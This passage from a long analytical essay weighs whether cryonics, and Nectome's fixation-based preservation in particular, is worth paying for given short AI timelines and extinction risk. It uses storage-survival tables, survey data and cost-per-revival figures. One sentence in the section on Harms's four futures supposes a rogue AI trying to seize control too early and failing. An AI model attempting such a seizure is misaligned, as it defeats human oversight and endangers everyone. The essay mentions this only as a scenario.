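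Nectome's method is meant for a planned death. *Less Dead* describes it as an end-of-life procedure, and Harms recommends that clients use a legal assisted death, at or next to the place where the team will operate. Oregon allows this only for people whom doctors expect to die within six months. Harms estimates that perhaps three-quarters of Americans could qualify somewhere before they die, if money were no obstacle and they were willing to look for pessimistic doctors. That seems optimistic, since Oregon also requires patients to be able to make the decision themselves, which excludes people with advanced dementia.

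Very few healthy 30-year-olds will die in the next ten years in a way that suits a planned preservation. When a critic pointed this out, a member of Nectome's staff agreed that most young, healthy people don't die in such ways, but said that many customers have parents and grandparents whose risks are different, and that most want to buy for someone they love. Nectome makes its contracts transferable partly for this reason.

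*Planning for preservation in the age of AI* (2026), an essay that Nectome paid for, similarly concedes that if benevolent AI is about to arrive, some young people would be fine either way, but their parents, their grandparents and children with cancer might not be. Nectome has an interest in selling to relatives, but old people's death rates support the point, and an 80-year-old parent will probably die of an illness that gives some warning. A discount card is still a poor way to pay for that parent's preservation, because it reaches its full value only after ten years. A transferable contract also doesn't help if the parent doesn't want to be preserved.

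### Cheaper ways to reach the cure

The money for cryonics could also be spent in other ways. Another critic in the 2014 discussion said defenders treated the choice as "cryonics or nothing", when a young person could join a gym, work on other health risks, and sign up later if preservation improved. A supporter answered that with immortality at stake, a 91% chance is much better than a 90% chance. The critic replied that this doesn't favor cryonics if something else gives the same extra percentage point for less money.

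Preventing a death is worth much more than preserving the person afterwards, because someone still alive doesn't depend on P, S or R. With the earlier short-timeline figures for storage and revival (S at 0.6 and R at 0.7) and the lower P for sudden deaths, a 30-year-old who dies has a 5.6% chance of coming back. Cryonics raises their chance of reaching the cured world by about 0.11 percentage points over ten years. Cutting their risk of death by about an eighteenth would raise it as much. For a 65-year-old, whose chance of coming back is about 10%, cryonics adds 1.8 points, as would cutting their risk of death by a tenth.

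Some precautions easily reach those levels. About 12 in every 100,000 Americans die on the roads each year. A 30-year-old with average exposure who halved that risk, by driving less and never after drinking, would gain about 0.06 percentage points over ten years. That is roughly half the benefit of cryonics, and they would spend almost nothing to get it. Most smokers of any age would gain far more by quitting.

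Screening is harder to judge. One participant in the discussion wondered about a yearly full-body MRI to catch cancer early. Others pointed out that scans also find harmless abnormalities, and treating these can be riskier than leaving them alone. Doctors could scan again later and treat only what has grown, but waiting is harder than it sounds for both doctors and patients. Established screening for particular cancers has much better evidence behind it, and insurers often cover it.

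None of this makes cryonics a bad purchase for someone who has already taken the cheap precautions. One member said in the same discussion that they had joined because they had effectively run out of lower-cost options. People in this position can judge cryonics by its price per expected revival. On the figures above, ten years of Alcor membership starting at age 30 costs $8,900 for a 0.11% chance of being revived, or about $8 million per expected revival. Starting at 65, it costs about $49,000 for a 1.8% chance, or less than $3 million.

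Those prices are high, but not absurdly so. *How much should we value life?* takes $10 million as a typical value for a life with about 50 years left. On that basis, cover is a fairly good deal for the 65-year-old and a marginal one for the 30-year-old. It would be a bad deal for the 30-year-old if p(doom) halved S.

The same essay argues that people who take a technological singularity seriously should expect to live about 10,000 years on average, and should value their lives accordingly. Cryonics then becomes well worth the money even for the young, but so does every other way of avoiding death. By the essay's estimate, the annual cost of the risk of dying while driving rises from about $250 to about $25,000, which probably makes driving not worth it. Anyone who uses an enormous V to justify Alcor's dues should therefore be at least as worried about driving.

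## Would early AGI make revival more likely for people preserved now?

A cure for aging in 2037 would come too late for a cryonics member who dies tomorrow, but early AGI could still make their revival more likely. It could raise S, the chance that storage lasts until revival, by shortening the wait. It could also raise R, the chance that somebody then achieves revival and offers it, by repairing more damage than human researchers ever could or by making whole brain emulation possible. It cannot change P, the chance that enough information survived the preservation.

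### How much does a shorter wait help?

Suppose that every year there is a 1% chance that something ends the storage, such as a bankruptcy, a lawsuit or a fire. The chance of lasting *t* years is then 0.99 to the power *t*. The same sum for other rates gives:

| Yearly chance of loss | Chance of lasting 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98% | 94% | 82% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
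| 2% | 82% | 55% | 13% |

If a preserved person has a 1% chance each year of being lost because their cryonics organisation fails, cutting the wait for revival from a century to a decade makes them about two and a half times as likely to remain preserved until then. At 2% a year they are six times as likely, and at 0.2% only 20% more likely. A shorter wait therefore matters less to people who already trust cryonics organisations to last.

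The historical record gives only a rough idea of how often cryonics organisations collapse. Those that collect the money in advance have done much better than the first ones, which relied on relatives to pay. Harms puts the two largest, Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, at about 250 patients each over about fifty years. Together they have operated for about a hundred years without a collapse. If the yearly chance of collapse had been 3%, both would have survived only about one time in twenty. At 1%, both would have survived more than a third of the time. The record therefore fits a rate of 1% or lower, and makes anything much above 3% unlikely. This evidence is weak, because the two are survivors of a larger group and have operated only in the United States in fairly stable times.

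Patients can also stay preserved if the organisation storing them collapses. When the storage company CryoSpan shut down in 2002, another cryonics organisation took in its patients.

Harms guesses that if AI were not about to change everything, the start-up Nectome would have a 40% chance of failing within fifty years. That averages about 1% a year, but new companies usually fail early. Someone preserved in 2027 would face Nectome's riskiest years whether AGI arrives in 2035 or 2095. A shorter wait would mostly remove the later, safer years, so it would help less than the table suggests.

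### What if AI makes the wait more dangerous?

A constant rate implies that the next ten years will be about as risky as any other ten. If AI advances very quickly, they may be riskier. A financial crash could wipe out the trust funds that pay for storage, or a war could cut off supplies. In the early 2025 discussion, one participant suggested separating the risk that comes with time from the risk that comes with technology. Short timelines reduce only the risk that comes with time.

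Patients who wait a century will probably still be in storage when AGI arrives. Early AGI brings the danger of that transition forward, and increases it only if a rushed transition is more dangerous than a slow one. Suppose, to favor the long wait as much as possible, that a century without AGI carried no risk except a 1% chance each year of losing the store. The ten-year wait would still be better unless the transition had at least about a 60% chance of destroying the store. If the annual risk were 0.2%, a 16% chance would be enough to make the long wait better.

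The example calculation at the start used an S of 0.6 for short timelines. If the wait is ten years and storage has a 1% chance of failing each year, an S of 0.6 implies a one-in-three chance that the transition ends the storage, through human extinction or something less drastic. Some people would put that chance far lower or far higher.

### How soon after AGI could revival come?

Ten years is also an optimistic wait, because AGI would only be the start of the work on revival. The best available forecast comes from *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), which surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Respondents estimated the year by which somebody would have emulated at least one member of a species so closely that the emulation's behaviour was indistinguishable from the original's. The median answers were 2045 for a tiny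 worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. For a human, the median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2075 and 90% by 2200.

The question didn't mention AGI. Some respondents may have allowed for it and others not, and all of them answered before the AI advances of 2025 and 2026. One rough way to add AGI is to assume that it arrives in 2040, Erdil's median date for full automation, and speeds up the remaining 85 years of research:

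| Research speed after 2040 | First human emulation | Wait for someone preserved in 2026 | Chance of lasting at 1% loss a year | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2125 | 99 years | 37% | 14% |
| Twice as fast | 2083 | 57 years | 56% | 32% |
| Ten times as fast | 2049 | 23 years | 79% | 63% |

Patients would benefit a good deal even if AI only doubled the pace of research. Whether AI could speed it up tenfold depends on how much of the work is thinking. AI could probably use existing data to work out quickly how neurons behave, but somebody also has to scan the brain. At a resolution of 8 nanometres, fine enough to follow individual connections, an image of a whole human brain would take up more than two billion terabytes. The microscopes and storage for that don't exist, and building them would take time however good the design.

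Brain emulation has only reached insects so far. In early 2026 Eon Systems, which Song co-founded, connected a simulated fruit fly brain to a simulated body. Song called the result a "partial upload" in the discussion of Nectome's launch. The model uses very simple neurons and leaves out the nerves in the fly's body, so the software estimates from the brain's activity which way the fly would move, then moves the body that way. One critic replied that the hard part is simulating neurons well enough for the brain to learn, and that the fly simulation doesn't address this.

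The first person emulated would probably also have a brain in excellent condition. A patient whom Alcor froze after a day's delay would have to wait for better technology, and might not be recoverable at all.

### What can't intelligence repair?

Some damage is hard to repair but loses very little information. For example, a vitrified brain can crack as it cools to the temperature of liquid nitrogen, because its outside shrinks faster than its inside. The pieces still fit together, so a capable enough AI with fine enough tools could match up the broken edges. Other damage destroys the information needed to repair it. Once a connection between two neurons has dissolved, many different brains could have left the same remains, and no AI, however intelligent, could tell which one did.

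A superintelligence could still make very good guesses. It would know how human brains are usually wired, and it might have the person's genome, letters and videos, and their friends' memories. It could use these to build someone who fits all the evidence. But a great many possible people with different private memories would fit, so the result might be closer to a convincing imitation than to the patient. Nectome, which sells an alternative to conventional cryonics, rightly makes the same point about the conventional method in its launch post. It says a superintelligence might be able to reconstruct the damaged structure, but it is unclear whether the information is still there.

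This limits what AI can do for a patient. If P is 30% and S is 60%, raising R from 40% to certainty raises the chance of revival from 7% to 18%. If P is only 5%, the chance can't exceed 3%. Within that limit, better AI can partly make up for worse preservation. Patients whose brains are badly scrambled but still contain the information therefore gain the most from very capable AI. Patients in near-perfect condition gain less because they might need only a good scanner, and those whose memories are gone gain nothing.

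### Is it better to freeze the brain or fix it first?

When conventional cryonics works, no ice forms, but the cryoprotectant draws water out of the brain and shrinks it badly. The shrunken tissue is so dense that researchers have trouble seeing whether the connections between neurons survived.

The best evidence that they do comes from a 2026 preprint by 21st Century Medicine, the company that developed Alcor's cryoprotectant. According to the abstract, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, rabbit brains had no visible ice damage but had shrunk enough to obscure the fine detail. In small samples of human cortex, the cells and synapses (the junctions between neurons) were dehydrated but mostly intact. Partly diluting the cryoprotectant restored the normal shape of the main cortical cells.

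The human samples are impressive because the conditions were poor. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a review of the preprint, reports that the man's brain had been short of oxygen for two days before legal death, and that three more hours passed before perfusion (pumping the fluid through the blood vessels) began. The samples then spent four years in liquid nitrogen. The preservation is better than one would expect from Nectome's account of its competitors. But a few samples of cortex are weak evidence about the rest of the brain, and recognising a synapse is easier than tracing it back to the two neurons it connects.

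Nectome's method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, starts with a chemical fixative related to formaldehyde. The fixative bonds proteins together and locks the tissue in place within minutes. The team can then add cryoprotectant slowly enough to avoid shrinking the brain. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 comparison of methods, describes Nectome's method as the only one shown to preserve a mammal's connectome, the complete map of connections between its neurons, in a form likely to last a century. It rates cryoprotectant without fixative as promising but unproven in whole mammalian brains.

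Nobody knows how to reverse fixation, so reviving someone with a fixed brain would require either emulation or machines that could undo chemical bonds throughout the body. Vitrified tissue, by contrast, can sometimes work again after rewarming. *Scientists Successfully Freeze and Rewarm Mouse Brain Slices* describes a 2026 experiment in which slices of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, recovered function after vitrification. According to *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, worms that had learned a behaviour still showed it after researchers vitrified and revived them. But those worms have about 300 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human, and nobody has independently repeated the experiment.

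For someone who expects very capable AI, this comparison favours fixation. Technology that could repair a conventionally preserved brain could probably also read a fixed one, but no technology can replace lost structure. People who think an emulation would merely be a copy of them have more reason to prefer the conventional method, though they would need it to work much better than it usually does.

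Fixation also reduces the risk from instability. Nectome plans to store its clients in industrial freezers at −32 °C. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) reports the team's calculation that, at about that temperature, key molecular structures would degrade by only 0.1% in roughly 6,000 years. Nobody can directly test this projection from chemistry. The more useful claim for a turbulent decade is that a fixed body stays stable at room temperature for weeks or months, so it could remain preserved through a long power cut. A conventional patient would thaw a few weeks after the nitrogen ran out.

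### How good is the evidence for Nectome's method?

Song's original method worked only on an animal that was alive and under anaesthetic when the pumps started. Doing this to a human would be illegal almost everywhere. A legal procedure has to wait until the heart has stopped, by which time the brain's blood vessels are starting to close.

Song's team published its solution in March 2026 as a preprint, *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*. They worked on pigs, whose hearts and brains resemble ours. According to Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026), the team inserts a catheter roughly ten minutes after cardiac arrest, flushes out the blood and pumps in fixative. Under light and electron microscopes, the brains appeared well preserved and the researchers could trace the connections. The paper's most important finding is that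 the team has to start washing out the blood within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest. Nectome works to a stricter limit of 12 minutes, which Song found in earlier experiments on rats.

The limit is tight in practice. In Song's first attempt on a pig, in 2021, the surgery took 22 minutes and whole sections of the brain got no fixative. With practice, the team cut the surgery time to between four and seven minutes. But missing the limit doesn't prove that the memories are gone, since animals have recovered from as much as half an hour without blood flow to the brain. The danger is that any parts of the brain the chemicals miss will keep decaying or freeze unprotected.

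Outsiders have checked the method twice, but neither check covered everything Nectome now offers. Song (2026) describes both in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth, who started that foundation, watched for three days as Song preserved a rabbit and a pig. Hayworth sealed the samples with tamper-proof stickers and imaged randomly chosen regions himself. He and another neuroscientist, Sebastian Seung, traced neurons through the images and agreed that the method deserved the foundation's prizes. According to the foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*, the large-mammal prize required intact connections across an entire pig brain. The test was demanding, although Song had once volunteered for the foundation. But it tested the older procedure, which began before death.

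Andrew Critch, who co-founded a fund considering a grant to Nectome, witnessed a test of the newer procedure on a rat. The team waited five minutes after the rat's heart stopped, to imitate the time surgery takes on a human, and then spent nine hours preserving it. They kept half of the brain at −32 °C overnight and the other half in an oven at 60 °C. Critch picked slices with a random number generator, sent them to a microscopy laboratory at Berkeley, and consulted several neuroscientists. He concluded that the connections were traceable in both halves, and recommended an investment of $550,000.

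Results in humans are much worse. Song's best result came from a 46-year-old man who died of ALS, and the team began perfusion about 90 minutes after his death. Some regions of his brain got no fluid, and Hayworth judged that even the better regions were not traceable. A planned death doesn't solve the problem if the fixative arrives late. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes a 2026 case in which doctors removed the brain at an autopsy 20 hours after an assisted suicide and soaked it in fixative. Synapses were still visible, but the tissue was full of holes.

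When Harms visited in March 2026, Nectome had not yet preserved a paying human client. The pigs it had preserved were young and healthy, and they didn't die from the drugs that Oregon patients must swallow, which can take hours to stop the heart. Harms gives a 45% chance that problems will prevent full perfusion in at least a quarter of human cases. He expects Nectome to lose significant parts of many early clients while it learns, but he still thinks it is probably the best option available.

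### Does a perfect structure contain the person?

Even a perfectly preserved brain is useful only if its structure holds the person's memories. Both large surveys on preservation are mainly about whether it does. The wording of their questions matters because people often quote the results as the chance that cryonics works.

| Who answered | What they had to assume | What they estimated | Median |
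|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientists | Successful aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation | The chance that enough information remains to decode at least some long-term memories, in theory | 41% |
| Neuroscientists | A detailed map of one animal's brain, plus recordings of brain activity from others of its species | The chance that an emulation could in theory reproduce that animal's long-term memory behaviour | 40% |
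| Neuroscientists | The same kind of map, plus recordings from that animal itself | The same | 62% |
| American doctors | Preservation within minutes of cardiac arrest, with scans and biopsies showing intact structure down to the synapses | The chance that a significant amount of the information behind memory and personality remains, so that revival may be possible "even in the distant future" | 25.5% |

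Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues emailed about 4,400 neuroscientists and offered them $20 or $75 to take part. Only 7% of the larger group and 12% of the memory specialists responded, and about a quarter of respondents didn't finish. The median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 75% and 10%. The memory specialists were less optimistic than the others, at 30% against 50%, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

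The same three researchers carried out the doctors' survey, *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, in October 2025. They recruited 150 primary care doctors and 184 specialists through an online platform and paid them for about 15 minutes. One of the three works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which promotes preservation, so the team has an interest in favourable answers. But the questions look reasonably fair, and the answers are not especially favourable to cryonics.

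Neither survey included a question about whether AGI would make revival more likely. AGI shouldn't affect the answers to these questions much, because respondents were judging whether the information is there for any future technology to use. Someone who becomes convinced that AGI will arrive in 2030 has no reason to raise the 41%, only to expect that people will find out sooner whether it was right.

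P for a real patient is one of these medians multiplied by the chance that the structure survives at all. For a typical cryonics client, multiplying the neuroscientists' 40% by Harms's 15% chance of adequate perfusion gives a P of about 6%. This is probably too low, since some information may survive in regions that the fluid never reached. If a planned fixation succeeds 75% of the time, which is only a guess, P is 30%. Using the doctors' 25.5% instead of the neuroscientists' 40% lowers the two estimates to about 4% and 19%.

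On these numbers, a well-planned preservation makes revival about five times as likely as a typical one does. Cutting the wait from a hundred years to ten makes revival about two and a half times as likely, assuming a 1% yearly risk of loss during storage. A dying member can't affect when AGI arrives, but may have some control over where and how they die.

### Who would revive the patients, and who would pay?

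Preserved people are legally dead, so they can't vote or sue anyone for failing to revive them. Whether anyone chooses to revive them will depend on the organisations that look after them, their surviving relatives, and how much revival costs.

The main benefit of a short wait is that a patient's spouse and children will probably still be alive after ten years and may badly want them back. After a hundred years, nobody alive will have known the patient. Love alone may not be enough, since some families stopped paying the early cryonics organisations after a year or two. But those families were paying for storage with no end in sight, and a single payment to get someone back is much more attractive.

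The sooner a patient is revived, the less time their fund has to grow. Harms estimates that Nectome will set aside about $30,000 per client, around a hundred times the yearly cost of storage. If the investments earn 4% a year after inflation and storage takes 1%, the fund grows to about $40,000 in ten years but to nearly $580,000 in a hundred. So if AI could revive someone in 2037, they might be unable to afford it. AI might also raise investment returns and lower the price of revival. The price matters more, since the first revivals will surely cost far more than later ones.

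The total cost of revival would be small for a rich society. Alcor and the Cryonics Institute have about 500 patients between them, so even at $1 million each, reviving them all would cost about $500 million, which one wealthy donor could pay. But because there are so few patients, no government would lose many votes by ignoring them. Living patients would also have a strong claim to be treated first.

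The order of revival matters too. Doctors would probably start with the people in the best condition, who are mostly the most recently preserved, and somebody would have to volunteer for the first attempts. Nectome interviews its clients about such choices in advance. A client can ask, for instance, to wait until 1,000 other people have been uploaded and liked it. Waiting would make the procedure safer for that client, but would use up some of the time that early AGI had saved. Clients can also ask Nectome to cremate them if it is about to lose custody of their bodies. Cremation would prevent revival by anyone with no concern for their interests, but also by anyone who would have treated them well.

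## What is cryonics worth if AI may cause human extinction?

People in cryonic storage can be revived only if someone is around to do it. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to refill the flasks or scan the brains, and cryonics members will have gained nothing. Some people who expect that outcome conclude that cryonics is worthless.

The risk of extinction makes cryonics worthless only if extinction is certain. If p is the chance that AI causes human extinction before anyone could revive a given patient, the benefit of cryonics is multiplied by 1 − p. The timing of extinction within that period makes no difference, because if it comes while the member is still alive, nobody preserves them, and if it comes later, the preserved patients are lost. A 40% risk therefore leaves 60% of the benefit, and a 95% risk leaves 5%.

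Extinction would also end the payments, so the expected cost falls too, though by less. Someone who plans to pay for ten years can expect to pay for eight if the risk of extinction in that time is 40%, and for a little over five if it is 95%, assuming extinction would come halfway through on average. The next table applies this to the earlier illustrative prices for Alcor membership. Those prices assumed an S of 0.6, which included a one-in-three chance that the arrival of AGI would end the storage. To avoid counting that danger twice, the table uses an S of 0.9 before accounting for the extinction risk.

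| Extinction risk | Benefit that remains | Cost that remains | Price per expected revival, joining at 30 | Joining at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | $5.3 million | $1.8 million |
| 5% | 95% | 97.5% | $5.4 million | $1.9 million |
| 40% | 60% | 80% | $7.1 million | $2.4 million |
| 95% | 5% | 52.5% | $56 million | $19 million |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | about 50% | $530 million | $180 million |

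If a revived life is worth $10 million, the typical value used earlier, ten years of cover stops being worth its price at an extinction risk of about 64% for the 30-year-old and 90% for the 65-year-old. These thresholds are no more reliable than the guesses about preservation and revival used to calculate them. Still, a 5% risk hardly changes the price, and a 40% risk raises it by only a third.

### How high do experts put the risk?

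Estimates run from well under 1% to over 99%, partly because people are answering different questions.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining) by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely the same outcomes were to happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. The second question covers only some of the cases in the first, so its probability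 can't be higher, which shows that these estimates are very rough. The survey is also several years old, and AI has advanced enormously since.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is at the other end. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times profile, opens with Yudkowsky telling the reporter at their first meeting that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him.

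Under any of the survey medians, cryonics loses at most a tenth of its value. The argument that cryonics is worthless therefore depends on an estimate of extinction risk far above the typical expert's. It could still be right, since most of the researchers surveyed don't study extinction professionally, but anyone who uses it is relying much more on an unusual view about AI than on a view about cryonics.

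### Have the pessimists changed their minds about cryonics?

In early 2025, Martin Randall wondered in *Cryonics support is a cached thought?* why so few supporters of cryonics had publicly changed their minds. A cached thought is a conclusion that somebody keeps repeating without checking whether the reasons for it still hold. Randall argued that short timelines and high risk make cryonics less attractive, so support should have become rarer among people who believe in both. Signing up is still correct under some preferences and beliefs, Randall accepted, but a few people should have changed their minds publicly, and Randall hadn't noticed any who had. One reply supported the argument by rerunning a cost model assuming a cure in 2030, which made joining a loss at every age.

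The silence is weak evidence that people haven't thought the question through. As another participant pointed out, only a few thousand people in the world have ever signed up, and cryonics was never very common even in Randall's community, perhaps because most of its members are young. People who quietly decide against joining have no earlier decision to retract. One participant gave high extinction risk as a reason for never joining, but only because Randall had raised the subject. Existing members with cheap term insurance may not have thought reconsidering was worth an afternoon.

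Randall's main example was Yudkowsky, who argued strongly for cryonics early on. In *You Only Live Twice* (2008), Yudkowsky told readers who had already decided in favour to sign up immediately. *Normal Cryonics* (January 2010) went further. It describes a gathering in Florida for young cryonics members, where some of the children had been signed up since birth. Yudkowsky came away convinced that parents who can afford to sign up their children and don't are "lousy" parents, and that cryonics for a child matters more than the parents' trips to the cinema or to good restaurants. He also asked people who found the idea strange whether anyone would be the first to opt out to save $300 a year if everyone at the office were routinely signed up.

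That judgement of parents is hard to reconcile with a 99.5% chance of death by AI. An American child between 5 and 14 normally has about a 0.15% chance of dying over ten years. If extinction is nearly certain within that time, almost every child who dies will die in the catastrophe, where cryonics is useless. A parent who believed this would do better to give the child something to enjoy now than to arrange cryonics.

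Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have said so, though. By Randall's account, he became quieter about cryonics as his p(doom) rose, but has recently said that signing up is better than "immanentizing the eschaton". The phrase means trying to bring about heaven on earth, here by rushing to build superintelligence. He was replying to people on Twitter, one of whom wanted to live forever and thought AGI offered the better chance of it. Randall called the reply valid. But it compares cryonics with something Yudkowsky considers catastrophic, so it would be true at almost any p(doom) and doesn't show whether he still thinks cryonics is a good buy. He clearly emphasizes cryonics less than he did, but that may simply be because a person who expects everybody to die has more urgent things to write about.

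The 99.5% also needs some care, because Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, and he wants to prevent that. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he stood by the title of his 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a debate in January 2026. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it, and said he would count the result as a success if humanity survived, even if there were a conventional war. If such a treaty held, superintelligence would not cure aging any time soon, and people would go on dying of heart disease and cancer. People would therefore still have a use for cryonics in the futures Yudkowsky is working towards.

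### What else would the money buy?

The comparison in the October 2025 discussion between signing up for cryonics and going to college relies on the idea that a choice matters only in futures where it changes something. If everyone dies in 2032, including cryonics members, a non-member is better off only by whatever they bought with the money before then.

How much better off someone would be without cryonics depends on what they would buy instead. One participant in Randall's thread pointed out that a high risk of extinction and short AI timelines also make saving for retirement much less valuable. Someone who earns more than they need, and would otherwise put the money into a pension they will probably never draw, gives up very little by paying for cryonics.

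This works because the extinction risk cancels out. At a risk of 40%, a dollar in a pension and a dollar spent on cryonics each lose two fifths of their value, so someone choosing between the two doesn't need to know p at all. The same applies to a dying member who could leave the insurance money to their children instead, since the children would also lose their inheritance if the world ended. (Short timelines could reduce the value of a pension further if AI makes everyone rich, or increase it if AI takes everyone's job.)

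Another participant replied that this might be right for people who have already retired, but that everyone else should move money out of both retirement and cryonics and into holidays, sabbaticals and other things with value now. A holiday taken in 2027 would still have been worthwhile if humanity went extinct in 2032. Randall later made this point more generally in a separate post, writing that past good years are "banked" and nothing can reverse them. For example, a child saved from malaria in 2016 has already had ten more years of life.

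The probability of extinction, p, does matter when the alternative is present enjoyment. Suppose that without any extinction risk, someone would value cryonics at twice what the same money could buy them today. At a risk of 40%, cryonics is worth 1.2 times as much as spending the money now. At 50% the two are equal, and at 90% spending the money now is worth five times as much. The participant who had raised the point about retirement agreed in principle, but said they had almost run out of ways to make themselves happier with money. Some people are in that position, particularly in the technology industry, but most could easily find a pleasant use for $900 a year.

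One online commenter, writing on the premise that Yudkowsky is right and only a miracle can save humanity, went much further. The commenter recommended cancelling cryonics, treating civilisation like a hospice patient whose remaining time is worth improving though nobody expects a cure, and donating to causes that help people now, such as malaria prevention. Delaying the catastrophe by a year would still be worth a lot, the commenter added, but hospice care should become the focus once delay was no longer feasible, and possibly sooner. This advice is consistent if extinction is certain, but not if its probability is 80% or 90%, because the remaining chance of survival is then worth a great deal of effort.

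### Would the hours be better spent on reducing the risk?

Some people who haven't signed up object to the time it takes more than the money. The participant who had never got round to it estimated that signing up would take tens of hours, and had plenty of work to do on AI risk. *cryonics sign up party*, an invitation to an event, promised to try to get everybody through the process in one evening. A commenter on *Normal Cryonics* listed sixteen steps, including finding notaries and choosing between organisations, and warned that the process could fail at any of them.

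Suppose signing up takes thirty hours and p is 40%. On the figures above, ten years of cover gives a 30-year-old about a 0.1% chance of revival. To improve their own chance of survival as much by spending those hours on AI safety, they would have to cut the extinction risk by about a tenth of a percentage point, which hardly anyone could do. The comparison reverses if they care equally about everybody. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk by even one trillionth saves 0.008 lives on average, eight times as many as signing up does. Signing up is therefore the better use of the time for a selfish person, but a perfectly impartial person with any skill at AI safety should keep working. Most people are somewhere in between, and can sign up on an evening when they wouldn't have been working anyway.

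In *jono s shortform*, jono was choosing a career, had a high p(doom), and thought that working against the risk would barely change it. The post asked whether to work on cryonics instead. One person replied that cryonics organisations were still operating and didn't seem short of talented staff. If p(doom) is high, a career in cryonics loses as much of its value as a membership does, so jono's argument favours such a career only over other work whose benefits would come in the distant future.

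### Harms's four futures

The fullest argument for signing up despite AI is Max Harms's 2026 essay *Planning for preservation in the age of AI*. Nectome paid Harms to write it after liking an earlier essay of his, so it is partly advertising. But Harms works at MIRI and says his view of AI roughly matches Yudkowsky's, so he is unlikely to be playing down the danger to sell preservations. He considers four futures.

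One possible future is a utopia in which, within a few years, AI systems design better AI systems that end poverty, disease and aging. Harms thinks of his 90-year-old grandmother, who might live to see it, and of her husband, who has already died. Young people might be fine without cryonics in this future, but tens of millions of people will die each year until it arrives. Harms also regrets the loss of their memories, such as those of growing up without electricity, which he doesn't think books can fully replace.

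In the second future, everybody dies. Harms concedes that preservation "doesn't matter very much" in this case, but replies that most other things lose their value too, including school, an unpublished novel and a child who may never grow up. He then considers a future in which extinction is very likely but not certain. He argues that cutting the risk from 95% to 92% is worth as much as cutting it from 3% to zero, so anyone who can buy a real reduction for the price of a preservation should do that instead. He thinks most people can't, and that they should compare cryonics with ordinary purchases such as a bigger house or foreign travel.

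In the third future, AI progress slows. Research might stall, a financial bubble might burst, or governments might agree to stop. AI would then change the world about as much as the personal computer did, at least for a while, and the usual case for cryonics would apply.

Harms thinks the fourth future, a messy mixture of the other three, is the most likely. A rogue AI might try to seize control too early and fail, causing a war and then a worldwide ban on civilian AI. Or AI systems might win legal rights, and courts might forbid training new ones. Harms argues that preservation is useful in nearly all such cases, and that Nectome's method suits them because a chemically fixed body can survive a long disruption.

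One reader called the essay beautiful as poetry but said its cost-benefit analysis was so shallow that they learned nothing from it. That is harsh, but Harms does leave out the numbers. The illustrative figures used so far can fill in some of them. In the utopia, cures arrive by 2037, S is 0.9 and R is 0.7. In the slowdown, no cure arrives in the person's lifetime, so they certainly die an ordinary death, and S and R are 0.5 and 0.4, as in the original long-timeline example.

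| Future | Chance that cryonics saves a 30-year-old member | A 65-year-old member |
|---|---|---|
| Utopia by 2037 | 0.17% | 2.7% |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |
| Slowdown, with membership kept up for life | 4.8% | 4.8% |

A 30-year-old is nearly thirty times as likely to be saved by cryonics in a slowdown as in a utopia. Someone that age who gives extinction a 90% chance, and expects humanity to survive only if it stops building AI, has a 0.48% chance of being saved by cryonics, compared with 0.17% for someone who is certain of a utopia by 2037. For young people, the value of cryonics can depend less on how likely extinction is than on what the world looks like if humanity survives. A pessimist like Yudkowsky, who hopes for a treaty to stop AI development, could have more use for cryonics than an optimist like Dario Amodei, who expects cures within a decade.

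The pessimist would also have to pay for much longer, and doesn't need to start paying yet. Nearly all of their 4.8% chance comes from cases where they die in old age, decades after it has become clear whether the treaty held. A cheap term policy that they can convert later would preserve most of that chance. A 65-year-old pessimist has much less time to wait before deciding.

### Which of Harms's reasons are about survival?

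Harms's arguments about parents and grandparents, a slowdown, and storage that can withstand disruption are all about survival, so they lose value in proportion to p.

Several of Harms's other reasons are about life before death. He writes that part of him has never really believed AI will transform the world, and expects to grow old and die much as people always have. Planning for preservation and retirement satisfied that part of him and left him freer to think about the stranger possibilities. Having a plan also makes it a little less traumatic when his wife goes to hospital. He adds that the hope of a very long life makes some people more patient and less reckless, and that working to protect loved ones is beautiful even if it fails.

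Extinction can't take away peace of mind that somebody has already enjoyed, so these benefits keep their value even at a p of 99%. But the comfort is no evidence that cryonics works, since a member could be just as much at peace with a preservation that destroyed their memories. Not everyone feels it, either. Steve Harris, a doctor who has been an Alcor member since 1987, commented on *Normal Cryonics* that signing up forces people to think about their own death in concrete detail, for hours or even days. Harris felt strong resistance despite having spent most of a year dissecting corpses. He also described a man who won a free Alcor membership in a magazine's essay contest on why he wanted to be preserved, and then couldn't go through with it. Harms gives no evidence beyond his own experience that cryonics makes people patient, but patience is a good reason for him to sign up, and for anybody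 who already knows they would feel the same.

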